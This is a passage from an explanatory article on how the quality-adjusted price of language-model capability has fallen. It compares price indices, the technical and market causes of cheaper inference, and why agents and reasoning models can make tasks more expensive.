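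This decline came entirely from more capable models, not from lower prices per token. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, but their average capability was 1.46 standard deviations higher in July 2026 than in January 2025. One standard deviation of extra capability typically went with a price about 75% higher. Zhu values the improvement at 0.58 a year in logs, and subtracting the 0.07 rise in posted prices leaves the fall of 0.51.

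The decline was also uneven, with half of it (on a logarithmic scale) coming in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2% in either month. Starting the series one month later leaves out the February drop and lowers the measured rate of decline from 40% a year to 35%.

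The index stopped falling in 2026. From January to July it rose by about 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. The lowest price of reaching a high score still fell sharply around that time, as in CatalystNeuro's example. Zhu's series probably ends too early to include the July price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna.

An earlier version of Zhu's paper included August 2026 and reported that prices fell 52% a year (0.73 in logs). Zhu withdrew that figure because the extra fall came from switching to a different price source in August.

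### Why the capability scale matters

No single test covers every model, so Zhu estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks together. The method, borrowed from educational testing, assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

logit(score) = sharpness × (capability − difficulty) + error

The scale links older models to newer ones through ten benchmarks that have enough scores from models released both before and after July 2024. If those ten are unreliable, the whole scale is affected.

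Zhu therefore checked whether models of similar overall capability scored similarly on each linking benchmark, regardless of release year. Nine benchmarks had enough data, and six failed the check: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8k and three older tests of common sense and school science (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC). Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

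Removing the six barely changed the order of the models. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.998, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The measured fall in price changed much more, and the size of the change depended on how Zhu handled uncertainty about each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertain capability | Fall with all ten benchmarks | Fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible values | 0.51 in logs (40% a year) | 0.34 (29%) |
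| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

Zhu chose the random-draw treatment before seeing the results. It makes the link between capability and price look weaker than it is, which is why it gives the slowest fall with all ten benchmarks. Removing the six benchmarks lowers the rate by only 0.17 under this treatment, and the interval around that change includes zero. Under the other two treatments, removing them lowers the rate by 0.40 and 0.51, and both intervals exclude zero.

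The rate of price decline can change even when the ranking of models does not. In an invented example, model X has a capability of 0 and costs 1 dollar, and model Y has a capability of 1 and costs 4 dollars, so one extra point of capability quadruples the price. A month later, model Z arrives with a capability of 2, also at 4 dollars. At the old prices, a model that good would have cost 16 dollars, so the price of that capability has fallen fourfold.

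Suppose a different set of tests scores the three models 0, 2 and 3. The order is the same, and Z is still one point above Y. But the price now quadruples over two points, so it only doubles with each point. A model as good as Z would have cost 8 dollars at the old prices, so the fall is only twofold.

Zhu's data showed much the same pattern. Without the six benchmarks, the average model improved by almost the same amount, but each standard deviation of capability had a much smaller effect on price. When Zhu treated the estimates as exact, one standard deviation multiplied the price by about 2.7 with all ten benchmarks and by about 1.6 without the six. Unlike a leaderboard, a hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

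It is unclear which set of benchmarks gives the better estimate. Zhu's own check selected the six, so the slower rates do not prove that those benchmarks were contaminated, and the other four may still be contaminated. The central estimates range from 29% to 59% a year, at least four times the matched-model rate. But without the six, two of the three intervals also include no fall.

The distances between capability scores matter even more when an index divides price by the score. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, does this for leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and estimates a fall of 38.5% a year. It uses Epoch AI's capability index, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Dividing by these scores treats GPT-5 as about 15% more capable, but the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If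 every score were 100 points lower, the same gap would make GPT-5 look 67% more capable, and the price would seem to fall faster.

### Indices weighted by use

Zhu's main index gives little-known and popular models equal weight. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter traffic from February 2024 to October 2026 and weighted each model's price by the number of tokens it processed. Their hedonic index fell 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. It controlled for capability and also for speed, how much text a model could handle, whether it was a reasoning model and whether its weights were open.

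Their matched-model index fell only 14% a year when every model counted equally. Weighted by tokens, it rose about 11% a year, because two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that later went up. As in Zhu's data, the price of capability fell because new models entered the market and buyers moved to them, while prices of existing models hardly changed.

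The different weights probably explain part of the gap between 40% and 71%. Among the 56 models for which Zhu had OpenRouter usage records in 2025, a hedonic index fell about 7-fold over the year when each model counted equally, and more than 20-fold when models were weighted by tokens. The interval around the weighted estimate is wide, from about 5-fold to 58-fold, but even its lower end implies a faster fall than Zhu's main result. Prices may therefore have fallen considerably more for heavily used models than for all models on sale.

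The index's original start date does not obviously explain the gap. When Zhu extended the unweighted index back to February 2024, the estimated fall was slower, at 23% a year, and too uncertain to show that prices fell at all.

### The OECD index

The OECD turns its cloud price data into a quality-adjusted index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version of the index had fallen by an average of 80% in two years. According to Zhu, that version covered text, image and sound models from March 2023 to January 2025.

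The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from 2026, reports a fall of nearly 80% for text models alone between January 2024 and April 2026. Over 27 months, this comes to about 51% a year:

1 − 0.20^(12/27) ≈ 0.51

The first version's 80% fall over 22 months is about 58% a year. That version covered more kinds of model, so the comparison does not show that the decline slowed. Both rates are well below the 80% a year that a reader could easily take the headline figures to mean.

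The market also grew during the later period, from 22 text models in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, by the OECD's count. An index that averages over the market covers all these models, while a threshold chart uses very few of them.

### Why the threshold rates are higher

A formal index can fall as fast as a threshold chart if it follows the cheapest models. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) sorts models into tiers by capability, records the lowest price in each tier every month, and combines the monthly changes into one index. The index therefore tracks the price of a given level of performance instead of the price of a given model. In the example with the 10-dollar model and the new 1-dollar model, both would be in the same tier, so the index would record the full tenfold fall.

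Their index fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, and adjusting for this reduced the annual fall to 94%, or 16-fold, which is close to Emberson and Roodman's estimate.

| Estimate | Prices it follows | Period | Yearly fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | The same models over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All scored models, equally weighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
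| OECD | Text models, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 51% | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Paid models, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | 13 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, before the length adjustment | Cheapest model in each tier | Up to 2025 | 97% | 35 |

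The choice between the cheapest model and the average one cannot explain all of this spread. Zhu also used the hedonic index's data to track the lowest price among models above a fixed capability. That price fell 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, for models above the 75th percentile. Both rates are within Zhu's hedonic range.

One likely reason for the slower fall is that Zhu's series began after models had already passed its performance thresholds. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. When the series began, 14 models were already above the lower threshold and 7 were above the higher one, so the steepest part of the fall was probably over.

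The estimates also differ in how they treat models with equal scores. The threshold method assumes that a cheap new model fully replaces an expensive older one with the same score, but buyers often do not treat the two as interchangeable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, yet consistently processed less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Some customers may have been slow to switch, but the expensive models probably also had advantages that the tests did not measure. If so, the threshold method overstates how much the cheaper models benefited customers who stayed with the expensive ones.

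### Which measure suits which question

The threshold method suits a buyer who can switch freely between models, such as a laboratory that wants to classify a million documents and has found several models that do this well enough. It also suits questions about when a capability becomes affordable on a small budget, since that depends on the lowest price.

The matched-model index is the better guide for a company that stays with one model. Demirer and colleagues found in usage data from Microsoft's cloud service that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others sent more than 90% of their traffic to a single model.

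For national statistics, a hedonic index weighted by use is better because it covers the market and counts popular models more heavily. The choice of index has a large effect on measured output. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that US spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Using their 16-fold yearly price fall, they concluded that the real output of models in use grew about 39-fold a year. With Zhu's 40% yearly fall, the same spending growth would mean output grew only about 4-fold a year. Korinek and McKelvey caution that how well benchmark gains translate into economic value is uncertain.

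None of these indices measures what customers spend per token. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, while the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues, using data up to October 2026, estimated that the average price paid fell 17% a year. Many buyers chose better models instead of paying less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, although DeepSeek was selling models at about a tenth of established developers' prices. Anthropic never cut Sonnet's price, and the model lost three quarters of its revenue share within four weeks of its successor's release.

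## What made the same performance cheaper?

The price of a token depends on how much computing the model does to produce it, what that computing costs, how much of the hardware's capacity the seller manages to use, and how much the seller adds on top. A simple approximation combines them:

price per token = 2 × active parameters × cost per operation ÷ share of capacity used × markup

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. The 2 is there because, for each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. The cost per operation is calculated as if the hardware always ran at full speed. The markup is the price divided by the seller's hardware cost, so a seller with a markup below 1 is selling at a loss.

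Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for 2 dollars an hour. The chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.8 × 10^18 for a dollar. Meta's Llama 3 8B uses all of its 8 billion parameters for every token, so a million tokens take 1.6 × 10^16 operations:

(1.6 × 10^16) / (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 0.009 dollars

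If the chips ran at full capacity, a million tokens would cost less than a cent. In 2024 the fastest host using Nvidia chips charged 20 cents. Erdil estimated that such hosts charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent, which implies that this host was using only about 4% to 9% of its chips' capacity. It was selling very fast replies, which leave much of a chip idle.

The same formula gives a rough breakdown of the 1,000-fold price fall from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, so computation per token fell about 58-fold. That leaves a 17-fold fall due to other factors. These include OpenAI's threefold cut to the price of GPT-3 by September 2022, which a change in size cannot explain. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI never published the model's size.

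### Training small models for longer

In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a fixed training budget produces the best model when it is spent on about 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, according to *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). For the 8-billion-parameter version, that is about 1,875 tokens per parameter, or 94 times the Chinchilla figure.

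Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Llama 3 8B needed about 7 × 10^23 operations. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best use of that budget would have been a model with about 77 billion parameters, trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The larger model would probably have scored higher, but each token would have cost nearly ten times as much to produce. The Chinchilla rule covers only the cost of training, but a company with many customers also has to pay for every answer.

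Suppose a developer can match a 16-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one by using an extra 10^23 operations in training. The smaller model saves 16 billion operations per token, so after about 6 trillion tokens it has saved as many operations as the extra training used. OpenRouter's customers used more than 25 times that many tokens every week in October 2026, though across all the models on offer.

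This practice, known as overtraining, has diminishing returns. Xiao and colleagues describe a model's prediction error with a standard formula:

error = a / (parameters^α) + b / (training tokens^β)

More training text reduces only the second term. Once that term is small, the model's size limits its performance, and further text adds little.

The quality of the training text matters too. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in small models to larger and better training sets, and note that Meta cleaned Llama 3's data carefully. Appenzeller also credits better instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow requests, often using people's judgements of its answers. Instruction tuning can raise a model's scores without adding parameters.

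### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn from text that the teacher wrote, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student on the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show how plausible the alternatives were.

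The technique appears to be widespread. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared models' wrong answers to questions about obscure facts. Models from different companies almost never give the same wrong answer, but when Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and a model from one of four other companies were both wrong, their answers matched 36% to 50% of the time. Li suggests that Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5 heavily on a mixture of other models' outputs, though such comparisons can rest on only a few dozen questions.

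A distilled model is cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the teacher model it learns from. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a leading training run in 2026 costs about $1.5 billion. Bringing an existing open-weight model up to the previous leading level through distillation and further training costs about a fortieth as much, not counting the cost of building the teacher or the open-weight model.

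Distillation does not always produce an efficient model for its size. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B, which Google distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, performed better relative to its size than its parent. The others, including Llama 3.2 3B, were cheaper to run than their parents but performed worse relative to their size, perhaps because their developers had not trained them for long enough.

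### Using part of the network

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers consist of separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router chooses a few experts to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so it needs about one-eighteenth as much computation as a conventional model of the same total size.

The saving depends on having many users at once. The hardware has to keep every expert in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Erdil gives a formula for the share of experts that the chips must read when they process a batch of requests together, assuming that the router picks experts at random. If each token uses one expert in 16:

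share of experts read = 1 − (15/16)^(requests in the batch)

A single request uses about 6% of the experts, ten requests use 48%, and a hundred use almost all of them. A large host can share each read of the experts among a hundred customers, while someone running the model alone needs just as much memory to serve one person.

Measurements also show that the number of active parameters is only a rough guide to cost. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, with the conventional Llama 3.1 8B on the same chip. Based on active parameters alone, Qwen should have cost well under half as much. At 16-bit precision, it cost 36 cents per million output tokens, compared with Llama's 31 cents, because routing takes time and the unused experts still occupy memory. At 8-bit precision, Qwen was slightly cheaper, at 21 cents to Llama's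 24.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly models shrink at a given level of performance. They trained reference models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and used them, along with some larger models, to estimate how scores rise with size. This let them calculate how large a reference model would have to be to match any other model. They called the ratio of the two sizes capability density:

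density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ actual parameters

An 8-billion-parameter model that performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among 29 open-weight models doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they called the densing law. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that the version of the study published in November 2025 covered 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At these rates, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of 11 to 12 each year.

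The exact rate deserves some caution. It is based only on the record-setting models, and the reference sizes are extrapolated from much smaller models. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers included test-like material in their training data. Xiao's team also helped build MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the densest models in the study.

By one estimate, the cost of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell even faster, halving every 2.6 months and dropping 267-fold by August 2024. However, the 267-fold figure uses Gemini 1.5 Flash's input price of 7.5 cents. At its blended price of 13 cents, for input and output combined, the fall was about 150-fold.

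Recall of rare facts has not followed the densing law. Li tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on questions ranging from common knowledge to the founding years of obscure institutions. Larger models scored higher, but scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts about 1.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month.

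Li's explanation is that a model can learn one method and apply it to thousands of problems, but has to store each unrelated fact separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2% on Li's questions, and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 55.4%. Buyers who need obscure facts have therefore probably seen a smaller price fall than the MMLU charts show. However, Li counted refusals as wrong answers, and newer models often refuse more questions, so the scores may understate some newer models' factual knowledge.

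Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit. In Li's data, their recall depended more on their total parameters than on their active ones. They can store as many facts as a large model with the computation of a smaller one, if the host can afford the memory.

Large models and reasoning models also contributed to progress, alongside smaller ones. In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Erol and colleagues recalculated the lowest cost of a correct answer as if certain classes of model had never existed. They found that small models had been essential to the cost decline on basic quantitative problems, large models on questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models on difficult quantitative problems.

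### Cheaper operations

Newer chips do more computing for the same money, but they explain only a small part of the fall in price. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of the same computation would have fallen by a little under half over the 22 months in which the price fell 286-fold from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

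Lower precision can provide a similar gain immediately. A model's parameters are numbers, and quantisation means storing them with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. This rounding loses some detail, but a model can usually tolerate a good deal of it. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 70 at 8 bits, so the chip moves half as much data. The H100 can also perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.

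In practice the gain is often less than twofold. When Patil switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100, the maximum output rose by 31% for Llama 3.1 8B and by about 70% for two mixture-of-experts models. On the older A100 chip, which lacks circuits designed for this 8-bit format, Llama performed worse after the switch. Appenzeller expected 4-bit numbers to become common on Nvidia's next generation of chips and to give at least a fourfold gain over 16-bit numbers.

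### Fuller use of each chip

To produce one token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from its memory. For Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, an H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of parameters and only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. When the chip serves one user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time.

Batching lowers the cost per token by reading the model's parameters once to produce the next token for many users. By Erdil's simplest formula, an H100 could serve about 300 requests in the time it takes to serve one, which would cut the cost per million tokens from about $2.70 to less than one cent. Real systems save less, partly because the chip must also store and read the text of each conversation.

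Patil measured the effect by sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at different rates. The costs are based on an assumed chip rental price of $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens (dollars) | Median wait for the first token (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 3.75 |

The same model on the same chip cost 24 times as much when the chip was nearly idle as when it was full. In Erdil's figures, the chip reached only about 30% of its peak speed even at its busiest. Most of the saving was possible without a noticeable wait, but saving the last few cents meant delays of several seconds. Providers can offer half-price service to customers who are willing to wait because their jobs use capacity that would otherwise be idle.

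More customers can lower a provider's cost per request by keeping its chips busier, even if the model doesn't change. This probably helped the large providers after 2022, but they have not published how much of their chips' capacity they used.

Caching also saves work when many requests begin with the same instructions or document, and Patil notes that providers' prices for cached input can be as low as about a tenth of the normal rate. Speculative decoding has a small model guess the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once. Erdil calculated that using Llama 3 8B to guess for Llama 3 70B could halve the time per token.

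### Lower markups

Competition between hosts keeps markups on open-weight models low, which limits what developers of closed models can charge for similar performance.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds a statistical break in price trends in May 2024 and attributes it to competition. That month DeepSeek started a price war by selling DeepSeek-V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't rule out technical progress, because OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month at a much lower price than GPT-4. The test also had only 16 prices from before the break.

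The study also cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that cost 55 cents per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI charged 15 dollars for o1. It argues that the gap reflected OpenAI's market power, since no firm could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing, neither of which is certain.

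### How much each factor contributed

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in the price of running a test into the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. They used the prices of open-weight models to estimate costs. If prices fell faster among all models than among open-weight ones, they attributed the difference to shrinking markups. They then removed a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs and attributed the rest to algorithms, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

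The table applies this method to their yearly factors for models on the price-performance frontier. The last three columns multiply to give the first.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Better algorithms cut the price by an estimated factor of about 3 a year on both tests. On a logarithmic scale, they account for 70% of the fall in price on the science questions and 48% on the mathematics problems. Competition accounts for 9% and 37%, respectively.

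The result is less precise than the agreement between the two tests suggests, with 90% intervals for algorithms of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. It also depends on the choice of models. When all open-weight models are included, not just those on the frontier, the factor for algorithms drops to 1.9 on the mathematics problems and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A factor below 1 means the price rose after adjusting for hardware, although the interval also allows for a fall.

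The hardware adjustment may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues took it from Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% improvement in performance per dollar lowers costs by 23%, not 30%. Using 23% would raise the estimates for algorithms to about 3.5 and 3.6.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* divides the cost reduction very differently, attributing −0.9% to graphics chips and 103.7% to a residual, which it interprets as software and architecture. But the residual includes everything the calculation did not measure, such as price wars, and the study's price history consists of 62 prices collected by hand. The result is therefore weak evidence that better hardware made no difference.

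The densing law's 11-fold yearly fall in parameters is much faster than the 3-fold estimate for algorithms, partly because Xiao and colleagues counted parameters, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of a whole test. A smaller model that generates three times as many tokens loses part of its cost advantage. The densing law also covers an earlier period, when developers were moving from lightly trained models such as the first Llama to heavily overtrained ones.

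### What the price data cannot separate

Open-weight prices fall at the same rate as costs only if hosts' markup or loss stays a constant percentage of cost. Suppose hosts charged 50% more than their costs in April 2024 and, while competing for customers, 20% less than their costs in November 2025. Prices would have fallen almost twofold, or about 1.5-fold a year, with no technical progress. That would reduce the estimate for algorithms on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to about 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, but they could not identify other prices that were below cost.

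Prices also don't reflect who paid for the training. Meta paid to train Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and the companies that host the model don't have to recover that cost. When a developer spends more on training so that a smaller model can match a larger one, the price of using the model falls and the method records algorithmic progress, even though some of the cost has only moved from one company to another.

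Some improvements belong to more than one category. Four-bit numbers save the most on chips with circuits built for them, so the gain comes from both hardware and software. Larger batches need clever scheduling and enough customers to fill them. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues compared the prices of older and newer models at roughly the same time, when hosts could run all of them on current chips. This largely removes the hardware trend without a separate estimate, but the resulting figure for algorithmic progress still includes quantisation and better scheduling.

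### Which gains can continue

Markups can fall only until prices reach costs, or a little further for as long as investors will cover the losses. Gundlach and colleagues cite this limit to explain why the distinction matters for forecasts, since technical progress could continue long after competition stops lowering prices. The gains from using chips more fully are also limited. A host that already reaches 30% of peak speed can gain at most another factor of about three.

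Quantisation also cannot go much further. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4 halves the size twice, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Appenzeller doubted in 2024 that this source of savings would last. According to Matsuoka, methods for compressing the stored text of conversations are already close to their theoretical limit.

Overtraining depends on a supply of good text, and public data can barely keep up with demand, according to Tsinghua University's paper on the densing law. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design brings a large one-time saving, and developers then have to make the models sparser to save more. Mixtral 8x7B used 28% of its parameters for each token, DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5%, and GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June 2026, uses 5.4%.

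Developers can repeat distillation with every new generation, using each leading model to train cheaper ones. This will keep lowering the price of last year's performance for as long as someone is willing to pay for the next expensive model. Improvements in data and training methods have no obvious limit either, though no one can predict when the next large one will come.

Hardware normally improves every year, but a memory shortage has disrupted this. Contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept rising in the second, according to Matsuoka's July report. Manufacturers had shifted most of their production to memory for AI chips and servers, and substantial new factory capacity was not due until 2027 or 2028. Memory makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's materials.

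The shortage raises the cost of new chips but not of those already in data centres. Matsuoka estimates that in 2026, moving a given amount of data through memory cost 3.2 times as much on newly bought chips as on older ones that were already paid off. Established companies can therefore keep their prices low while they have spare capacity, but new competitors will struggle to match them. Over time this could weaken the competition that helped bring markups down.

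In Matsuoka's scenarios, computing power per dollar improves by 25% a year in normal conditions and by 10% if the shortage lasts. With a 3.2-fold yearly gain from algorithms, the price of a given level of performance would fall 4-fold a year in the first scenario and 3.5-fold in the second. Even if hardware costs doubled in a single year, the price would still fall 1.6-fold. But if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, the low end of the GPQA Diamond interval, a doubling of hardware costs would raise the price by a third.

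## Does a cheaper token mean a cheaper task?

A cheaper token makes a task cheaper only if the model doesn't use so many more tokens that the saving disappears:

cost per answer = price per token × tokens per answer

Suppose a model costs 10 dollars per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens. The answer costs half a cent. A later reasoning model costs only 2 dollars per million tokens but writes 15,000 of them, most of them intermediate steps. Its answer costs 3 cents, six times as much, despite the lower price per token.

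Models with the same price per token can still cost different amounts to use. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at identical prices, and Willison quotes Google's claim that Argon has "lower token spend per turn".

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent is a model that works through a task in many rounds, for example by opening files, running a program and reading the error messages. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, four times each. On average, a repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a single coding question that required reasoning.

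Most of the tokens an agent uses are input tokens, because it resends the whole history of the task to the model in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens over 50 rounds, or 2.55 million, although the history never exceeds 100,000 tokens. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total.

The next table shows the cost of this example at OpenAI's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that the model writes 500 tokens a round and that the cache covers everything the model has already read. The rates per million tokens are $8 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output.

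| | One short question | Agent, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 2,450,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 25,000 |
| Total cost | 2.8 cents | 2.78 dollars |

The agent uses about 1,700 times as many tokens but costs only about 100 times as much. Without the discount for cached input, the agent would cost $21.40. Even with the discount, input makes up nearly two thirds of the cost. Bai and colleagues likewise found that input dominated the cost of agents even with caching.

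The number of tokens is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models' predictions of their own token use were systematically too low.

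Some models use more tokens than others for the same work, a difference that posted prices don't show. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, so it wasn't just because some models attempted harder problems. On the 100 tasks that none of them solved, Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens than on the solved ones, and GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

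### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues estimated what it cost to run the best available model on GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching any given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold.

The price of a given score can fall while the price of using the best model rises, because the best model's score changes from year to year. Suppose the best model scores 60% on a test and costs 1 dollar to run. A year later, a small model scores 60% for 20 cents, and a new leader scores 75% for 5 dollars. The price of a 60% score has fallen fivefold, and the price of using the best model has risen fivefold. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost per question is for a fixed score, so it can't be used to predict next year's bill for a customer who always moves to the newest leading model.

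Tasks cost the most when a model reasons at great length. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Higher spending also accounts for part of the progress in test scores, at least in a statistical sense. Gundlach and colleagues fitted two trends to the same scores, one that ignored the cost of each run and one that held it constant:

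logit(score) = α + β × time

logit(score) = α + β × time + γ × log(cost of run)

If adding cost to the equation shrinks β, some of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending. For models on the price-performance frontier, adding cost cut β on GPQA Diamond by about half, from 1.30 a year to 0.68. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

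The finding that half of the progress coincided with higher spending applies to one test and one selection of models. Holding cost constant reduces β by only about 15% on the mock AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. On the mock AIME, models that cost 10 cents to run took only about three months to match the scores of 1-dollar models. When Gundlach and colleagues used just the seven models that had set new records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant did not change β, though seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of spending. The finding also doesn't show that spending caused the improvement, since newer models that cost more to run differ from older ones in many other ways.

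### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that models are becoming more expensive to use because of how developers now improve them. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model learns to reason somewhat better with the same number of tokens, and also to make good use of far more tokens. In the early reasoning models that Ord examined, most of the gain came from longer reasoning, which used about 30 times as many tokens.

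The two kinds of gain differ greatly in cost. By Ord's rough estimate, the first rounds of reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training. Using 30 times as many tokens multiplies the cost of every answer by 30, and the total cost of answers, unlike the cost of training, grows with every new customer. If a model cost $100 million to train and $200 million to run over its lifetime, these changes would raise the training cost to $101 million and the running cost to $6 billion.

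Ord also doubted that developers could avoid the problem by training more. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that using 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far on the logit scale that the charts approximately follow. Matching the first improvement through training alone would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (100 × 100). Large increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training cost. Once it makes up half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers would pay for with every use.

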